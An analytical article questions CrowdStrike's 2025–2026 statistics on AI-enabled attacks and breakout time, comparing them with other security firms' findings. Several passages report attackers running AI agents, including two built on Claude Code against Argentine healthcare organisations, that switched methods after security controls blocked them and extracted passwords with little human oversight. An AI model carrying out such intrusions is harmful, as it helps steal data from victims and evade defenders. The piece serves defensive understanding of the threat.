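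These cases leave little doubt that attackers used AI, but it is less clear how much they gained from it. CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware, and concluded that AI still mainly improved existing methods. It also mentioned evidence that some attackers had run operations through AI agents with little human oversight, but saw no sign of this at scale.

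### What does the 89% rise measure?

In its 2026 report, CrowdStrike announced an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. The figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, including any they carried out without it, so it doesn't measure the increase in attacks that used AI.

CrowdStrike's own numbers suggest that it counted everything these groups did. A chart in the AI chapter shows a 134% rise in incidents for the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER. The ransomware chapter gives the same 134% rise for all the intrusions CrowdStrike saw from the group, which totaled 198 in 2025. The AI chart also includes FANCY BEAR, even though CrowdStrike has a low opinion of the group's AI malware.

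The press release again went further than the report in its subheading, "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". Its text matches the report's finding, which is that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89%. The "almost half" that Kurtz gave on CNBC in December 2026 is a different kind of figure because it describes the attacks themselves.

The 89% figure doesn't show that AI made these groups more active. CrowdStrike doesn't say in the AI chapter how many groups it counted or how much AI use qualifies a group. A busy group also leaves more evidence. PUNK SPIDER's 198 intrusions gave CrowdStrike 198 chances to find an AI-written script, while a group with five intrusions might use AI just as much and never be counted. The groups counted would therefore tend to be ones that had grown, even if AI had not caused the growth.

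The groups on the list do seem to have grown faster than average, since all interactive intrusions rose only 27% in the year to June 2025. A fairer test would compare the 2025 growth of groups that CrowdStrike already knew to be using AI in 2024 with that of similar groups that weren't.

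## What does breakout time measure, and has AI shortened it?

AI probably had little to do with the fall in breakout time that CrowdStrike reported in February 2025. The average was already falling before chatbots were widely available, and CrowdStrike didn't credit AI until a year later, when it gave no evidence specific to breakout time. The evidence that AI sped up some attacks in 2026 is much stronger, but CrowdStrike has published no average for that year and now wants to drop the measure.

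### Why defenders time it

The first machine an intruder controls is often an ordinary employee's laptop, with little on it worth a ransom. The intruder usually wants to reach something more valuable, such as the servers that hold a company's files or user accounts. If defenders cut off the laptop before the intruder reaches other machines, they have only one machine to clean. After that, they must find out where else the intruder has been, and a ransomware gang may be able to lock much of the network.

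According to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, with an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes. It also promoted a "1-10-60" rule, under which security teams were to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in 10 and deal with it in 60. A team that met these targets would have beaten the average intruder of 2021 by more than half an hour, but by 2024 it would have been too late. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that the rule is now "kind of dead".

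### The figures

The 48-minute average that CrowdStrike gave in its 2025 report covers interactive eCrime intrusions. The next edition added the average for 2025 and a chart going back to 2021:

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

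The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, compared with 51 in 2024.

CrowdStrike described the latest change, from 48 minutes to 29, as "a 65% increase in speed". That is correct, because 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65, but the time itself fell by only 40%. The same report describes the change from 2021 to 2025 as "roughly a 70% reduction", which is a reduction in time. Breakout time fell by 69 minutes over that period, and 50 minutes of that drop had happened by 2024, but a reader who compares the two percentages could conclude that nearly all of it came in the last year.

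### What an average can't show

CrowdStrike gave the average without a median, a range or the number of intrusions behind it. This matters because a few slow intruders can raise an average a lot. Suppose five breakouts took 1, 10, 20, 60 and 149 minutes. The average is 48 minutes, but the median is 20, and a team that always responded in 47 minutes would be too late in three of the five cases. If the real figures are similarly skewed, the typical intruder is faster than CrowdStrike's average.

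The average can also fall without any attacker getting faster. If defenders in the invented example learned to stop every intruder within 90 minutes, the slowest breakout would never happen, and the average of the other four would be about 23 minutes. CrowdStrike's hunters do stop intruders before they reach a second machine, so this effect could explain part of the real fall. It's impossible to tell how much without knowing how many intrusions they stopped, and when.

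A change in the mix of attacks could have a similar effect. An intruder who talks a help desk into resetting an administrator's login can skip much of the work of reaching the next machine. If such attacks became more common, the average breakout time would fall even if each type of attack took as long as before.

The record breakout times of 51 and 27 seconds are each a single event. They show that a breakout can be that fast, but they are weak evidence of a trend. CrowdStrike also sees more intrusions each year, which makes it more likely to see an extreme one.

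### Attacks without a breakout

An intruder who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time, and some of the quickest attacks never go that far. CHATTY SPIDER, a callback phishing group, takes files only from the first machine and the shared folders it can open from there. In its 2025 attack on an American law firm, the group first tried to send files out 2 minutes and 44 seconds after an employee gave the caller control through Quick Assist. The firewall blocked this, and at 4 minutes and 3 seconds the attacker began moving files to Google Drive instead.

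CrowdStrike called this "Initial Access to Exfiltration in Four Minutes". Four minutes is how long the attacker took to start trying to exfiltrate, or remove, data. The company's timeline shows the attacker still working on the transfer almost an hour and a half after getting in, and OverWatch detected the activity before it was complete. CrowdStrike didn't say how much data left the firm, if any.

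The case appears in the report's section on breakout time, although there was no breakout. The 2025 edition's section on breakout time also includes an attack without a breakout, CURLY SPIDER's four-minute attack. Both cases are good evidence that defenders may have only minutes to respond, but neither was counted in the average breakout times of 48 and 29 minutes.

Attacks on cloud services fit the measure even less well. SNARKY SPIDER logged in to online services and began stealing data within five minutes of taking over an account, without needing to move between the victim's computers. As more companies keep their files in such services, breakout time will cover a smaller share of the attacks that matter to them.

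### Did AI cause the fall?

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the fall in breakout time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so AI chatbots can explain almost none of the drop from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022. They could have contributed later, and the largest percentage drop came in 2025, when criminals were using AI more. But whatever started the fall may well explain the rest of it too.

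CrowdStrike's 2025 report doesn't link the 48-minute breakout time to AI. The foreword says that language models were allowing attackers to increase the "scale and pace" of their activities, but this is a general remark that comes before the breakout figures. The section on breakout time doesn't mention AI.

CrowdStrike made a stronger claim about AI a year later. The foreword to the 2026 report says that AI "accelerated phishing and automated reconnaissance, shortening the time from initial access to impact". The accompanying press release linked AI to breakout time: "As AI accelerated attacks, the average eCrime breakout time fell to 29 minutes". It also quoted Meyers calling breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed".

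The rest of the report offers little support for this. Faster phishing can't shorten breakout time, which is measured only from when the phishing has worked. Automated reconnaissance could, if the intruder used it inside the network to find the next machine. But the section on breakout time again doesn't mention AI, and the chapter on AI gives no breakout times.

That chapter's best example is PUNK SPIDER, the ransomware group, which used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. Intruders often need stolen passwords to reach another machine, so AI could plausibly have saved the group some time. CrowdStrike didn't say how much, or how long the group took before it had the scripts. It judged that the attackers behind LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that queried a language model, seemed to be experimenting and didn't yet rely on AI for speed.

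CrowdStrike could test its claim with data it probably already has. It names several groups that use AI, so it could compare how their breakout times changed after they adopted AI with how those of similar groups without AI changed. The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" groups is a change in the number of attacks, so it doesn't show whether breakout got faster.

The speed also has good explanations that don't involve AI. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) attributes it to social engineering, which gets attackers into powerful accounts sooner, and to gaps between a company's cloud, login and office systems. Meyers told CyberScoop that attackers were "wriggling in between the seams". TechRadar (2026), covering the same report, instead wrote in its summary that generative AI "accelerates intrusions".

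At CrowdStrike's Fal.Con conference in September 2026, chief executive George Kurtz said he had been wrong to describe the 27-second breakout, the fastest of 2025, as machine speed. "This was human speed with better tools," he said, as Columbus reports. If a human carried out even the fastest breakout, AI isn't needed to explain the 29-minute average.

### What other companies measured

Other security companies also found that attacks were getting faster, but they measured different intervals. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident response team, reported in February 2026 that the fastest attackers it investigated went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. Unit 42 called this four times faster than the year before, which implies an earlier time of nearly five hours. Because the figure covers only the fastest cases, it is better evidence that attacks sped up, as CrowdStrike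 reported, than of how much they sped up.

Some gangs specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group, often one that deploys ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Columbus. Mandiant attributes the fall partly to the first group now often installing the second group's malware, or a connection for it to use, before handing over. Preparing the hand-off in advance could account for most of the reduction, so even a fall this large need not come from AI.

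Companies that do credit AI with faster attacks tend to describe longer stretches of an attack than breakout time. *AI compresses cyberattack timelines, targets ungoverned AI identities* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos believes AI has cut attackers' work from weeks to days. Sophos thinks AI's most immediate effect is speed and that it has produced no new types of attack so far. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case in which Unit 42 found that AI agents, programs that carry out a task step by step with little supervision, had helped an attacker do weeks of work in less than a day.

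The ten-hour and 29-minute figures are compatible because breakout time covers only the first move inside a network, which a skilled person with the right password can make quickly. AI may save more time in the slower work that follows, such as searching systems and trying one route after another. If so, breakout time is a poor measure of how much time AI saves attackers.

### AI agents in 2026

The evidence that AI speeds up attacks became much stronger in 2026. In October, CrowdStrike described four attackers who had used AI agents between May and August. It could see the agents at work because the attackers had left their tools in folders that anyone on the internet could open. For 2024, CrowdStrike could often only guess from the style of a script whether an attacker had used AI.

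One of the four attacked at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, using two agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One agent chose the next task and the other carried it out. When security controls blocked its first attempt in one network, the agent took 29 seconds to switch to another method, aimed at the server that manages user accounts. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from that server.

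Meyers told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour, while an agent issues about 1,500. He added that the agents used known techniques, only faster. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), an article from Fal.Con, reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 such attackers in 30 days. By October, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the entire first half.

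In July, Amazon also caught an agent in a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers. The agent completed its attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds and responded to each result in less than half a second. A decoy allows precise timing, but it's meant to be broken into, so a well-defended company might have delayed the agent longer.

None of this gives a breakout time for 2026 to compare with the earlier averages, and CrowdStrike may never publish one. Kurtz told the conference that "breakout time is over", and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, said there was "no gap left to measure". These claims seem exaggerated, since the agent in Argentina needed 17 minutes to get its passwords even after changing its method. They also suit CrowdStrike, which used the conference to promote Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors and restricts AI agents (Smith, 2026, *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con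 2026*). Meyers said the company was still debating what should replace the measure.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell, also says AI makes attacks faster. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without them, and cost little to run. But it wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency gave no timings, so its statement supports the claim that AI speeds up attacks but doesn't show by how much.

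The NCSC also found that the agents are noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. In September, AI agents ran most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation, which says it detected them in 19 minutes. Its volunteers then took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain the attack. When a response takes that long, it makes little difference whether an intruder reaches a second machine in 48 minutes or 29.
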